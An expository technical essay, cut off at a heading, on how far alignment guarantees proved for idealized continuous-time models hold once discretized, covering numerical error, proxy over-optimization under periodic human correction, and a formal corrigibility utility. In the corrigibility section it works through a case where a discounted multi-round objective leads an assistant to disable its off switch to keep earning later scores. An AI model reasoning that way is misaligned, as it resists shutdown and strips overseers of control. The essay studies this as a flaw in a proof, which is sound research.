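# How far alignment guarantees proved for idealized continuous-time models survive discretization

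## What is proved in continuous time and what a computer runs

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Some researchers try to prove mathematically that a kind of system will stay in safe states, accept correction or produce outputs with a chosen distribution. Their theorems nearly always concern an idealized model of the system, which may evolve in continuous time, represent any function, learn from unlimited data or calculate with exact real numbers. The program that runs on a computer takes finite steps, uses a network of limited size, learns from a finite sample and rounds its numbers, so the theorem may not hold for it.

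Researchers work with ideal models because calculus applies to them. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists convergence bounds and stationary distributions (the distributions into which a process settles) among the results that can be derived from continuous-time models of training. An ideal model also leaves out the details of any one implementation, so a single proof can cover many programs, provided someone measures how far each program is from the model.

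### The Euler step

An ordinary differential equation (ODE) gives the rate of change of a quantity x as a function of its current value: x′ = f(x). Few such equations have a solution that anyone can write down, so a computer follows the rule in steps. The simplest recipe is the Euler step. It takes the rate of change at the current point, treats it as constant for a short time h, the step size, and moves:

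x(new) = x + h f(x)

Many machine learning methods take such steps. In gradient descent, the basic method for training a network, the learning rate is h. Residual networks are a common design in which each layer adds a correction to its input. In *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe each of these layers as an Euler step with h = 1. They also describe sampling from a diffusion model, which gradually turns noise into data, as simulating a differential equation.

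The equation x′ = −λx, with λ a positive number, shows what can go wrong. Its exact solution is x(0) exp(−λt), which decays towards zero and never changes sign. The Euler step turns x into x − hλx, so each step multiplies x by 1 − λh. For λ = 1 and a start at x = 1 the program produces these values:

| Step size h | Multiplier | First values | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | decays, keeps its sign |
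| 1.5 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | decays, flips sign at each step |
| 2 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | never settles |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 | grows without limit |

For general λ, the program's behavior changes at step sizes 1/λ and 2/λ. Below 1/λ, the program behaves like the equation. Between 1/λ and 2/λ, it still converges to zero but overshoots at every step. Above 2/λ, it moves further from zero at every step, while the exact solution returns to zero. A program can therefore diverge even when the continuous-time system has been correctly proved stable.

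*Solving ordinary differential equations numerically*, a set of ENPC course notes, gives two runs with λ = 10, where the upper limit on the step size h is 0.2. With h = 0.18, the gap between two solutions with different starting points is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, so after fifty steps it is about 0.00001 times its original size. With h = 0.22, the gap is multiplied by 1.2 at each step and is about 9,100 times its original size after fifty steps.

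In a system with several components, the one with the largest λ limits the step size h for all of them. If the rates are 1 and 1,000, h has to stay below 0.002 even long after the fast component has become negligible, so following the slow one for five units of time takes more than 2,500 steps. Numerical analysts call such systems stiff. The implicit Euler step avoids this limit by using the rate of change at the end of the step instead of the beginning. Its multiplier for x′ = −λx is 1/(1 + λh), which is below 1 for every positive h. But each step requires solving an equation, because the end point appears on both sides, and when f is a large neural network this can take many evaluations of the network.

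### How errors accumulate

Stability is about whether the program eventually goes to the right place. The theory of how accurate it is over a fixed stretch of time relies on the Lipschitz condition. A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if moving its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than Ld. The function −λx has L = λ. A function with a jump has no such constant, and neither does x² on the whole line, because its slope grows without limit.

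The usual proof goes as follows. Start one step exactly on the true curve. The Euler step follows the tangent, and it misses by at most h²M/2, where M is a bound on the second derivative of the solution. Now suppose that the program was already a distance d away from the curve. The rates of change at the two points differ by at most Ld, so after the step the old gap is at most (1 + hL)d. Adding the misses of all T/h steps, each amplified by every step after it, gives

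error at time T ≤ (hM/2) × (exp(LT) − 1)/L

The error is proportional to h, so reducing the step size reduces it, but it also includes the factor exp(LT). Fjordholm (2022), in *Lecture notes for MAT3440*, derives a constant of the same exponential form and warns that it can be very large.

For x′ = −x, where L and M are both 1, the error bound with h = 0.1 and T = 10 is about 1,101. The actual error is 0.00002 at time 10 and never exceeds 0.02 along the way. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 11 million steps, but 200 steps are enough to keep the actual error below 0.01.

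The exponential in the bound reflects real error growth in some systems. For x′ = +x, which also has L = 1, the exact value at time 10 is 22,026, while the program, again with h = 0.1, has reached 13,781. The Lipschitz constant limits how fast two nearby solutions can separate but does not determine whether they separate or come together, so a bound that uses L alone has to allow for the worse case. With h fixed, that bound goes to infinity as T grows, so it gives no information about the long run, even for a system that behaves well forever.

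### Adding noise

Many of these systems are random, and the standard source of randomness in continuous time is Brownian motion, written W. Higham (2001), in *An Algorithmic Introduction to Numerical Simulation of Stochastic Differential Equations*, defines it as a continuous random path that starts at zero, whose change over an interval of length s has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s, and whose changes over non-overlapping intervals are independent. The typical size of a change is therefore √s, so over a time of 0.01 the path typically moves by 0.1, ten times as far as a quantity with speed 1. The path is so jagged that it has no slope anywhere.

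A stochastic differential equation (SDE) combines an ODE with this noise:

dX = f(X) dt + g(X) dW

Szölgyenyi (2021), in *Stochastic differential equations with irregular coefficients*, gives the usual names: f is the drift and g the diffusion coefficient, which sets the strength of the noise. The Euler-Maruyama scheme holds both fixed for the length of one step and then moves:

X(new) = X + h f(X) + √h g(X) Z

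Here Z is a fresh draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

Higham tests the scheme on dX = 2X dt + X dW, which has a known exact solution, so the simulated and exact solutions can be compared on the same Brownian path. On one path, steps of 1/64, 1/128 and 1/256 gave errors of 0.69, 0.16 and 0.08 at time 1. The errors differ from path to path, and there are two ways to average over paths. Strong error is the average distance between the simulated and true paths when both use the same noise. Weak error is the difference between an average computed from the simulation and the same average for the true process. Higham summarizes strong error as the "mean of the error" and weak error as the "error of the means".

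A scheme has order γ if its error is at most a constant times h^γ, where h is the step size. When the coefficients are smooth and Lipschitz, the Euler-Maruyama scheme usually has strong order 1/2 and weak order 1. Higham measured a strong order of 0.54 with 1,000 paths and a weak order of 0.99 with 50,000. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes about a hundred times as many steps in the strong sense and about ten times as many in the weak sense. Szölgyenyi notes that the strong order rises to 1 if the noise strength is constant.

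A simulation can be weakly accurate even if its paths resemble no true path. Higham replaces each normal draw Z with a coin flip, +1 or −1. The weak order stays at 1, but strong convergence is lost because the simulation no longer uses the noise that drove the true process. A guarantee about averages may survive this substitution, but accurate averages do not support a guarantee about single trajectories.

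Strong error gives some control over a single run. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its mean. It implies that the error at a given time is below h^(1/4) with probability at least 1 − C h^(1/4), for some constant C. With h = 0.0001, the error is below 0.1 with probability at least 1 − 0.1C. This guarantee is weak for safety purposes because it covers one moment at a time and the failure probability shrinks slowly as h decreases.

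These results require the Lipschitz condition. Hutzenthaler and Jentzen (2009) proved in *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method* that when the drift grows too fast, both the strong and weak errors can go to infinity as h shrinks. Jumps in the drift, which arise in optimal control whenever the best action switches abruptly, are less harmful. Szölgyenyi reports that for such drifts, in one dimension with constant noise, no method on a fixed time grid can in general beat strong order 3/4. Without noise, Euler's method can produce what looks like a solution where none exists. Szölgyenyi's example is an ODE whose drift is −1.5 above zero and +2.5 below it. The solution reaches zero and cannot continue, but the Euler steps keep moving back and forth across zero.

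For SDEs too, theoretical estimates of the weak error grow exponentially with the time horizon more often than not, as Angeli, Crisan and Ottobre (2023) remark in *Uniform in time convergence of numerical schemes for stochastic differential equations*. They also give conditions under which one constant works for all time. The influence of the starting point on later averages must decay exponentially, and the simulation's moments (averages of powers of its size) must stay bounded for all time. An error made at one step then acts like a slightly wrong starting point, so its effect fades and the total error stays bounded. For the Euler-Maruyama scheme with Lipschitz coefficients they obtain weak order 1/2, and they point to an earlier result with order 1 for bounded coefficients. The long-run guarantee therefore requires an assumption about the dynamics that does not follow from Lipschitz continuity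 alone, since x′ = −x and x′ = +x have the same Lipschitz constant but only the first satisfies the assumption.

In the study of training, the discrete updates are the real process and the SDE is a model of them. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues define a good model by its weak error, requiring that averages along the SDE and along the optimizer differ by at most a constant times a power of the learning rate, up to a fixed time. An engineer simulating an SDE can shrink h to get closer to the theorem, but an engineer training a network picks the learning rate to make training work, so the theorem has to apply at that learning rate.

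### What a guarantee asserts

Whether finite steps break a guarantee depends on what it asserts, and small average errors are no help to some guarantees.

A guarantee that every path stays inside a set can fail when the model is discretized. One of Higham's examples is dX = (2 − X) dt + √X dW, whose solution stays positive if it starts positive, because near zero the noise fades and the drift pushes upwards. The Euler-Maruyama scheme fixes the noise strength at the start of each step, so a large enough negative normal draw can take X below zero, where √X has no real value. From X = 0.01, with Higham's step size of 1/200, this happens in roughly one step in 400. Higham's program takes the absolute value under the root as a precaution. A smaller step size makes such exits rarer but doesn't rule them out. A program that checks the state only at the steps also can't show what a continuous process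 does between them.

Weak error is the natural measure for guarantees about averages, such as an expected cost below a limit. These guarantees tend to weaken in proportion to the error. An error of 0.01 in the average loosens the guaranteed limit by 0.01, and halving the step size roughly halves that change.

Claims about convergence in the limit behave differently, because they can fail once the step size h crosses a threshold. Higham's test case is dX = −3X dt + √3 X dW, for which the average of X² goes to zero. The Euler-Maruyama scheme multiplies that average at each step by (1 − 3h)² + 3h. This factor is 7 for h = 1, 1.75 for h = 1/2 and about 0.81 for h = 1/4, so the average decays only in the last case. The threshold is h = 1/3. Without noise it would be 2/3, so the noise halves the permissible step. At h = 1/2, almost every path still goes to zero, but the average of X² grows without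 limit because ever fewer paths reach ever larger values.

A conservation guarantee, which says that some quantity never changes, can fail at every step size. A frictionless weight on a spring keeps its total energy constant, but with mass and stiffness equal to 1, each Euler step multiplies the energy by 1 + h². Fjordholm simulates ten units of time in 40 steps, which is enough to raise the energy about elevenfold. Taking 1,000 steps over the same period still raises it by about 10 percent. Implicit Euler, which fixes the instability described above, reduces the energy instead.

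Finally, a guarantee may be that the distribution of outputs is close to a target distribution. How useful such a guarantee is depends on how closeness is measured.

### Distances between distributions

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance between the ideal model and the program is 0.02, and the ideal model gives a harmful answer with probability 1 percent, then the program gives one with probability at most 3 percent.

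KL divergence is the log-ratio of the two probabilities, averaged under the first distribution. With the ideal model first, it is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.97) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.03), or about 0.009. With the program first, it is about 0.013, so the order matters. It is infinite if the first distribution can produce something to which the second gives probability zero. KL divergence is useful because it adds up over steps and the total then limits total variation, which is at most the square root of half the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality).

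The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving probability, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) uses the version with squared distances, but the unsquared version is enough here. In the example, the Wasserstein distance is 0.02 if the harmless and harmful answers lie one unit apart, and 1 if they lie fifty units apart.

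These measures can give very different values. Suppose the ideal model always outputs 0.500 and the program always outputs 0.501. The Wasserstein distance is 0.001, but total variation is 1, its maximum, and KL divergence is infinite. If outputs above 0.5005 are unsafe, the program is unsafe every time. So a small Wasserstein distance limits the probability of an event only when combined with an argument about what happens near the event's boundary.

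For two SDEs with the same noise strength, Girsanov's theorem gives an exact formula, stated by Mirafzali and Marinescu, for the KL divergence between their distributions over whole paths. It equals the KL divergence between their starting distributions plus half the average squared difference in drift, divided by the squared noise strength and integrated over time. If the noise strength is 1, the starting points are equal and the drift is off by 0.1 throughout, then after one unit of time the KL divergence is 0.005 and the total variation distance is at most 0.05. After 100 units, the KL divergence is 0.5 and the total variation distance is at most 0.5. The KL divergence grows linearly in time, which is far better than exp(LT). The formula covers both the error in a drift learned by a network and the error from the Euler-Maruyama scheme holding the drift fixed during each step. Because it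 divides by the squared noise strength, it blows up as the noise goes to zero and gives no useful bound for an ODE.

### Four sources of error

Finite steps cause only part of the gap between the ideal model and the program. This part is called discretization error, and a smaller step size h reduces it. Approximation error arises when the model class cannot represent the ideal function or training has not found it, and a smaller h does not change it. Sampling error comes from estimating with finitely many data points or simulated runs. It is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so using four times as many halves it. In one of Higham's experiments, the largest error of an average fell from 0.050 with 1,000 paths to 0.027 with 4,000.

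Other errors easily hide discretization error. In Higham's weak-error test, the discretization error at the smallest step, 1/512, is about 0.029. With 50,000 paths, the typical sampling error is about 0.003, small enough for the effect of the step to show. But this test used a noise strength of 0.1. At the strength of 1 used in the strong-error test, the typical sampling error would have been about 0.043, and the measured error at that step would have been mostly due to chance. If shrinking the step brings no improvement, the cause may be too few samples or a network that has learned the wrong drift.

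Rounding error is the fourth source, and smaller steps can make it worse. A computer stores each number with a fixed number of digits, so every step adds another rounding. Higham treats the effect as minor for ordinary simulations, where flaws in the random number generator typically cause errors first. But people train neural networks in coarser formats. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008. If a parameter is 1 and each step should add 0.001, rounding to the nearest number the format can store returns it to 1 every time.

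## Human correction at intervals and learned corrigibility

Correcting an AI system at intervals resembles taking Euler steps. Between corrections, the system pursues the goal it last received, just as an Euler step uses the rate of change at its starting point throughout. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when such supervision leaves people better off. The robot in their model moves continuously, so the finite steps come from the human's corrections.

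### Optimizing an incomplete proxy

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something people value. Utility U increases with every attribute. Possible states must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with every attribute, and each attribute has a minimum value. The designers cannot write down everything they value, so they give the robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot changes the state at a rate f(t), stays within the constraint and pushes the proxy towards its highest attainable value. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot does this.

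Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system that affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy, because these are easier to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. A proxy built from any other pair of attributes also ends in a loss of utility.

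Their over-optimization theorem gives the general condition. Suppose that for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility at least u is compact, meaning that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Then optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives utility down to any given u or below, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, without compactness, some proxy and some path avoid the loss.

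The proof uses compactness to show that some state has the highest proxy score among those with utility at least u. The robot can exceed that score by slightly lowering an attribute the proxy omits and slightly raising one it includes. The resulting state must have utility below u, because no state with utility at least u exceeds the earlier maximum.

For instance, suppose utility is s1 + s2, the constraint is exp(s1) + exp(s2) ≤ 2, and the robot starts at (0, 0) with s1 as its proxy. The robot cannot raise s1 above about 0.69, and each further increase in s1 requires a larger decrease in s2. If s2 can fall to −10, utility ends near −9.3. If the constraint is instead s1 + s2 ≤ 0, the feasible set is not compact, and the robot can raise s1 forever by lowering s2 by the same amount, while utility stays at 0.

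### Resetting the proxy

Suppose a human checks the state every δ units of time and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. Frequent correction alone does not guarantee safety, because however short δ is, some robot could do harm before the first correction, for example by raising a proxy attribute at a rate of 0.001 while lowering an omitted one at a rate of 1,000. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the best worst-case policy is to switch the robot off immediately, which gives a gain of zero.

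For their positive result, they therefore also assume that the robot's speed stays below a limit ε and that the robot is efficient, meaning it changes the omitted attributes no more than its proxy gain requires. They also assume that U is concave, C is convex and both are smooth.

The human builds the proxy from the J most sensitive attributes, where J is the number that the proxy can hold. An attribute's sensitivity is the rate at which U grows with it divided by the rate at which C grows with it, roughly the utility gained per unit of resource. The human scores the chosen attributes by the true utility with all other attributes frozen at their current values. Within some neighborhood of the current state, every efficient move that raises the proxy then also raises utility. For a short move, the gain is proportional to the distance, because resources flow from less sensitive attributes to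 more sensitive ones. The loss from changing sensitivities is proportional to the square of the distance, so the gain exceeds the loss if the move is short enough.

A robot that moves slower than ε and is corrected every δ units of time travels less than εδ between corrections. If the ball of radius εδ around its current state lies inside the neighborhood, utility stays above its starting value until the next correction. This condition depends only on the product εδ, so a person who reviews the robot weekly instead of daily can keep the same guarantee if the robot's speed limit is a seventh as high.

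### An example with two attributes

Let utility be s1 + s2 and let the constraint be s1² + s2² ≤ 100. Let zero be the lowest value of each attribute, since s1² + s2² increases with the attributes only where they are positive. The possible states form a quarter of a disc, and the best one is (7.07, 7.07), with utility 14.14. The robot starts at (6, 8), where utility is 14. The sensitivities are 1/(2s1) = 0.083 and 1/(2s2) = 0.063, so the human names s1 as the proxy. An efficient robot gives up only as much s2 as it has to, so it follows the edge of the disc towards (10, 0).

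Utility rises until the robot reaches the best state, then falls. At (8, 6), after an arc of about 2.84, it is back to its starting value of 14. The table gives the result of one interval for several values of εδ, with the robot moving at its top speed.

| εδ | State at first correction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6.77, 7.36) | 14.13 |
| 2 | (7.47, 6.65) | 14.12 |
| 3 | (8.10, 5.87) | 13.97 |
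| 5 | (9.10, 4.14) | 13.24 |
| 10 | (10, 0) | 10 |

Let φ be the angle in radians between the current state and the best one, measured at the center of the disc. The robot can travel an arc of 10φ to the best state and another 10φ beyond it before utility drops below its starting value, so the permitted arc is 20φ. With εδ = 1, progress is guaranteed only until φ = 0.05, where utility is about 0.018 below the maximum. This shortfall is proportional to (εδ)², so halving the interval reduces it to a quarter.

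From (6, 8), where φ is 0.142, one interval with εδ = 1 brings the robot to φ = 0.042, and the human should switch it off there. If the human continues instead, the robot overshoots to 0.058 on the other side. The human then names s2, the robot returns to 0.042, and it keeps alternating between these two points. Euler steps also alternate like this when h is too large for them to converge.

A faster robot travels the permitted arc in less time. Suppose the human set δ = 1 for a robot with speed 1, and an upgrade triples the speed. The robot then passes (8, 6) before the first correction, when the human finds utility lower than at the start. If the robot's speed kept doubling, the human would have to keep halving the interval between corrections to keep the guarantee.

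Shorter intervals between corrections do not reduce the error caused by misjudged sensitivities. At (6, 8), the sensitivity of s1 is a third higher than that of s2. A human who ranks them in the wrong order names s2, and the robot immediately moves away from the best state. After an arc of 1, utility has fallen to 13.73. A smaller misjudgment matters only near the optimum. If the human underestimates the ratio of the two sensitivities by a factor of 1.1, the ranking is wrong once φ is below 0.048, and the process settles there, with utility about 0.016 below the maximum. In the terms of the previous section, the delay between corrections causes discretization error and the misjudgment causes approximation error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality to future work.

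With more attributes, the process can also stop early when several are equally sensitive. For example, with three attributes, the same kind of utility and constraint, and a proxy that can hold only one attribute, the process can stop at (5, 5, 7.07). Utility there is 17.07, below the maximum of 17.32, but the theorem does not identify a proxy because s1 and s2 tie for the highest sensitivity.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remove this limit by requiring the robot to hold every unnamed attribute constant. The human then names the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades one for the other. In the example, trading s3 for s1 raises utility to 17.25, and trading s3 for s2 then raises it to 17.30. The proxy now equals true utility in every state the robot can reach, so the robot cannot overshoot, and its speed no longer matters for safety. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect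 it to be hard to build a robot that leaves a large and partly unknown set of attributes untouched.

### Ordered utilities for a corrigible assistant

Correction at intervals works only if the robot accepts the correction, a property researchers call corrigibility. Soares and colleagues proposed five criteria for it in 2015: the system shuts down when asked, does not stop people from pressing the off switch, does not try to get the switch pressed, builds only successors that also obey the switch, and otherwise pursues its task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a utility function for which obedience is the optimal policy.

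An assistant and a human play a game in which each sees only part of the true state. In one round, the assistant sends a message and then acts without approval, waits for approval, or shuts itself off. If it waits, the human lets it act or turns it off. Nayebi scores the round on five components.

| Component | Score |
|---|---|
| U1, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself off |
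| U2, switch access | minus the change in the expected chance that the off switch works |
| U3, truthfulness | +1 if every sentence in the message is true, otherwise −1 |
| U4, low impact | minus the average change in a set of other objectives, compared with doing nothing (from −1 to 0) |
| U5, task | usefulness, between −B and B |

The assistant maximizes α1U1 + α2U2 + α3U3 + α4U4 + α5U5, where the weights decrease from α1 to α5 and satisfy three further conditions:

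α1 > α3 + α4/2 + Bα5

α3 > α4/2 + Bα5

α4 > 2Bα5/c

Here c is the smallest non-zero penalty that U4 can give. Nayebi proves that under these conditions every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages and incurs no impact penalty. Within those limits, such a policy maximizes the task score.

The proof compares the worst case of a good choice with the best case of the bad choice it replaces. With B = 1, c = 1 and the weights 22, 12, 11, 10 and 0.1, an assistant that acts without approval scores at most −22 + 11 + 0.1 = −10.9, while one that waits scores at least 22 − 11 − 10 − 0.1 = 0.9. Waiting is better by a margin Δ1 of at least 11.8, whatever the human does. The same comparison gives a margin Δ2 of 11.8 for truth over lies and a margin Δ3 of 9.8 for avoiding impact. The last comparison assumes that a true message with no impact penalty is always available.

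A corrigible assistant can still do harm. Nayebi gives the example of a task with utility −2 and a human who approves everything. The assistant waits, tells the truth, receives approval and carries out the harmful task. Guaranteeing a benefit requires a vigilant human, who switches the assistant off whenever acting is expected to be worse than stopping. This human must also rule on every action, even if the assistant takes a thousand an hour, so the interval between corrections is a single action.

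### Errors within one round

A real assistant would learn the components from data and plan imperfectly. Nayebi's single-round bound covers both errors:

Pr(failure) ≤ (1/Δ1 + 1/Δ2 + 1/Δ3) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

Failure means that the assistant acts without approval, shuts itself down, lies or incurs an impact penalty. The control error ε_ctrl is how far the expected utility of the assistant's policy falls below the best achievable. The model error ε_model is the largest difference between the learned and the true weighted sum. With the weights above, the first factor is 0.27.

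This bound is linear in the errors, but the weights magnify them. If each learned component is off by 0.01 in the same direction, the weighted sum is off by 0.55, and the bound allows a failure probability of up to 60 percent. The best possible weights would lower this only to 54 percent. Lowering the bound to 1 percent with the weights above requires each component to be accurate to about 0.00017.

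Some of this is slack in the proof, because Nayebi measures the control error by the true utility, which the planner does not know. Measuring it by the learned utility instead, the same argument gives 2ε_model in place of 4ε_model. This halves the two failure probabilities and doubles the error allowed in each component, to about 0.00033.

The required accuracy also has to hold for every possible history. In the abstract, Nayebi describes the components as learned to a mean-squared error ε, but the theorem assumes a limit on the maximum error. A component that is wrong by 1 in one case out of a million and exact in the rest has a mean-squared error of 0.000001 and a maximum error of 1. Ordinary training and testing measure averages, so they don't establish a limit on the maximum error, which is especially a problem if the assistant's planning leads it towards the rare cases.

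### Errors over many rounds

For a game of T rounds, the assistant maximizes the sum of its round scores, with round t (counting from zero) discounted by γ^t for some γ below 1. Every assistant that it creates inherits the same utilities. Nayebi states the bound as

Pr(failure in any round) ≤ ε_γ × C_Δ × C_(T,1/γ)

with

ε_γ = ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)

C_Δ = 1/(Δ1 − ε0) + 1/(Δ2 − ε0) + 1/(Δ3 − ε0)

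C_(T,1/γ) = 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

ε0 = 2γB_max/(1 − γ)

The absolute value of one round's score is at most B_max = α1 + α2 + α3 + α4 + Bα5. This gives a bound, ε0, on how much a choice can change the value of later rounds, and each margin must exceed ε0.

The factor C_(T,1/γ) measures how errors add up over the rounds. A failure in round t counts only γ^t times as much for the assistant as one in round 0, so for a planner with a fixed total error, the permitted failure probability grows by a factor of 1/γ per round. The bound sums these probabilities over all rounds. With γ = 0.9, C_(T,1/γ) is about 17 for ten rounds and 339,000 for a hundred. The bound therefore grows geometrically with the number of rounds. Nayebi's summary of the work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, describes the failure probability as growing linearly, which is true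 only of its dependence on the errors.

The proof contains a slip that does not affect the result. At one step Nayebi subtracts the full possible loss in later rounds, although those rounds change only if the failure occurs. Weighting the loss by the probability of failure gives the stated bound.

The requirement that the margins exceed ε0 is more serious. Nayebi puts the limit at γ < 1/3 when c = 1, but the ordering of the weights makes it stricter. Because α1, α2 and α3 all exceed α4, B_max is more than 4α4, and Δ3 is at most α4. Together these bounds force γ below 1/9, and the condition on Δ1 lowers the limit to 1/11. An assistant that meets this limit gives the next round less than 1/11 of the weight of the present one, whereas reinforcement learning commonly uses discount factors of 0.9 or more.

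For larger γ, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards to a maximum size. Clipping every round to the same range cannot work once γ reaches 1/2, because the total reward from later rounds can then change by at least as much as any single round can gain. Later rewards would need tighter limits than the present reward.

The theorem's two other parts give only weak guarantees. The first concerns a measure of lost control that runs from 0 to 1. If no failure occurs, the probability that this measure exceeds λ is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)), which is 0.95 for ten rounds and λ near 1. The second guarantees the human a net benefit if the worst expected task utility is at least B. Since B is also the maximum, the worst expected utility must equal B, and the formula then allows no error.

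### Objections and a possible repair

Nayebi also proves that no single reward, maximized as a discounted sum, can satisfy all five criteria in every environment of a certain class. This result seems to apply to the weighted sum of five components too, since that sum is a single number. Nayebi answers that the gaps between the weights make the safety components strictly dominate the task. This holds within one round, because the task can never contribute enough to close a gap. Over many rounds, however, the safety scores of later rounds can outweigh the safety score of the current one.

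A commenter on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* argued that an agent that puts deference strictly first and plans under uncertainty will in practice attend only to deference, unless it plans just a short way ahead and can predict that period with certainty. Nayebi replied that the safety components, U1 to U4, each test a single step and only the task component looks ahead, so discounting does not affect the safety components.

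The reply does not fit the multi-round theorem's objective, because that objective sums the safety scores over time too. Suppose γ = 0.9, an assistant scores zero after shutdown, and it expects the human to turn it off this round. If it disables the switch, it loses 2α1 in deference now and less than 2α1 in other penalties, but it can gain up to 9α1 in deference scores in later rounds. It therefore resists shutdown so that it can keep earning those scores.

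The reply suggests a repair in which the assistant judges each choice only by the current round's safety scores. The single-round theorem then applies to each round separately, and the failure probabilities add. The table gives the largest combined error for which each bound stays at 1 percent, with the weights above and γ = 0.05 for the discounted sum.

| Rounds | Discounted sum | Each round separately |
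|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.0000001 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.00000000000003 | 0.004 |

The task component can still take future value into account if B in the weight conditions is replaced by B/(1 − γ), a limit on all future task value. With γ = 0.99 this limit is 100B, so the task needs a correspondingly smaller weight. The commenter accepted that the formalism works for such an agent but thought the difficulty was obtaining one. Nayebi likewise does not present the framework as a ready solution for current language models and names learning the components as the next step.

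Nayebi also recommends repeated audits. No program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, but an auditor can test the agent over a limited number of steps by running it many times. Nayebi's auditor declares an agent safe if its estimated failure rate is below 1/4, so an agent that fails in 10 percent of runs would usually pass, even though the definition of safety requires a failure probability of zero. Stricter thresholds require more runs, because after N runs without a failure, an auditor can exclude only failure rates above about 3/N with 95 percent confidence. Excluding a rate of one in a million takes about three million runs.

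## Langevin dynamics and stochastic gradient descent

Corrigibility theorems concern which action a system picks. Other guarantees concern how often a system with random outputs produces each of them, and a basic tool for these in continuous time is Langevin dynamics:

dX = −∇U(X) dt + √2 dW

Here X is a point in d dimensions, and the potential U is a real-valued function of X. The drift −∇U moves X towards lower potential, while the noise spreads it out. Under mild conditions, the probability density of X in the long run is exactly proportional to exp(−U), so choosing U determines this distribution. For example, raising the potential of a small region by 7 makes outputs there about 1,100 times rarer.

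Langevin dynamics leaves a density proportional to exp(−U) unchanged because two flows of probability cancel. If p is the density of X, the drift produces a flow of −p∇U. The noise moves probability from dense regions to sparse ones, and with noise strength √2 this flow is −∇p. When p is proportional to exp(−U), ∇p equals −p∇U, so the flow from the noise is p∇U, which cancels the flow from the drift at every point.

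### The bias of finite steps

The Euler-Maruyama version, known as the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, takes the steps

X(new) = X − h∇U(X) + √(2h) Z

These steps settle into a different distribution. For U = λx²/2, the target is a normal distribution with variance 1/λ. Each step multiplies X by 1 − λh and adds noise of variance 2h, so a variance v that no longer changes must satisfy v = (1 − λh)²v + 2h. The solution is

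v = 1/(λ(1 − λh/2))

With λ = 1, the variance should be 1, but it is 1.053 at h = 0.1 and 2 at h = 1. Once h reaches 2, which is again the stability threshold 2/λ, there is no long-run distribution. Below that threshold, running the program for longer does not remove the error, because the program converges to the wrong distribution.

Discretization distorts the probabilities of rare events more than it distorts the variance. The target puts 0.27 percent of its probability further than 3 from zero, while the program puts 0.35 percent there at h = 0.1 and 3.4 percent at h = 1. Even at h = 0.1, values further than 5 from zero are almost twice as frequent as they should be. If such values are the harmful outputs, the error in the safety guarantee is much larger than the 5 percent error in the variance.

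Small errors in each coordinate add up as the dimension grows. For d independent coordinates with λ = 1, the 2-Wasserstein distance is about h√d/4, so a fixed accuracy requires a step size proportional to 1/√d. *Dimension-free regimes for unadjusted Langevin in ridge-separable models* (2026) gives the same scaling for potentials whose curvature lies between two positive constants, and notes that Gaussian targets rule out a better scaling in this distance. But in the Gaussian case, a guarantee about one coordinate needs no smaller step as d grows, because each coordinate's variance at h = 0.1 is 1.053 for any d.

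### A bound for general potentials

Vempala and Wibisono proved a bound that covers many other targets in *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2019). They assume that ∇U is Lipschitz with constant L and that the target satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant c. The inequality means that exact Langevin dynamics shrinks the KL divergence to the target at least as fast as exp(−2ct). It allows potentials with several wells, but c becomes exponentially small as the barriers between the wells rise. For step sizes h up to c/(4L²), the bound is

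KL after k steps ≤ exp(−chk) × (KL at the start) + 8hdL²/c

The proof shows that, over one step, the KL divergence falls as in the exact dynamics, except for an error from holding the drift fixed. During the step, the noise moves X by a squared distance of about 2hd, so the squared error in the drift is at most about 2hdL². This bound gives the factor hd in the second term.

More steps reduce only the first term. Reducing the second requires a smaller h, so the total number of steps grows linearly with dimension and with the inverse of the KL target (*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, 2026). For a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the bound requires h = 0.00000125 to keep the bias at 0.01. The exact bias is about dh²/16, so a step about ten thousand times as large, h = 0.0126, is small enough. Even with a KL divergence of 0.01, an output with probability 1 percent under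 the target can have a probability of up to about 2.7 percent under the program.

### Potentials that grow too fast

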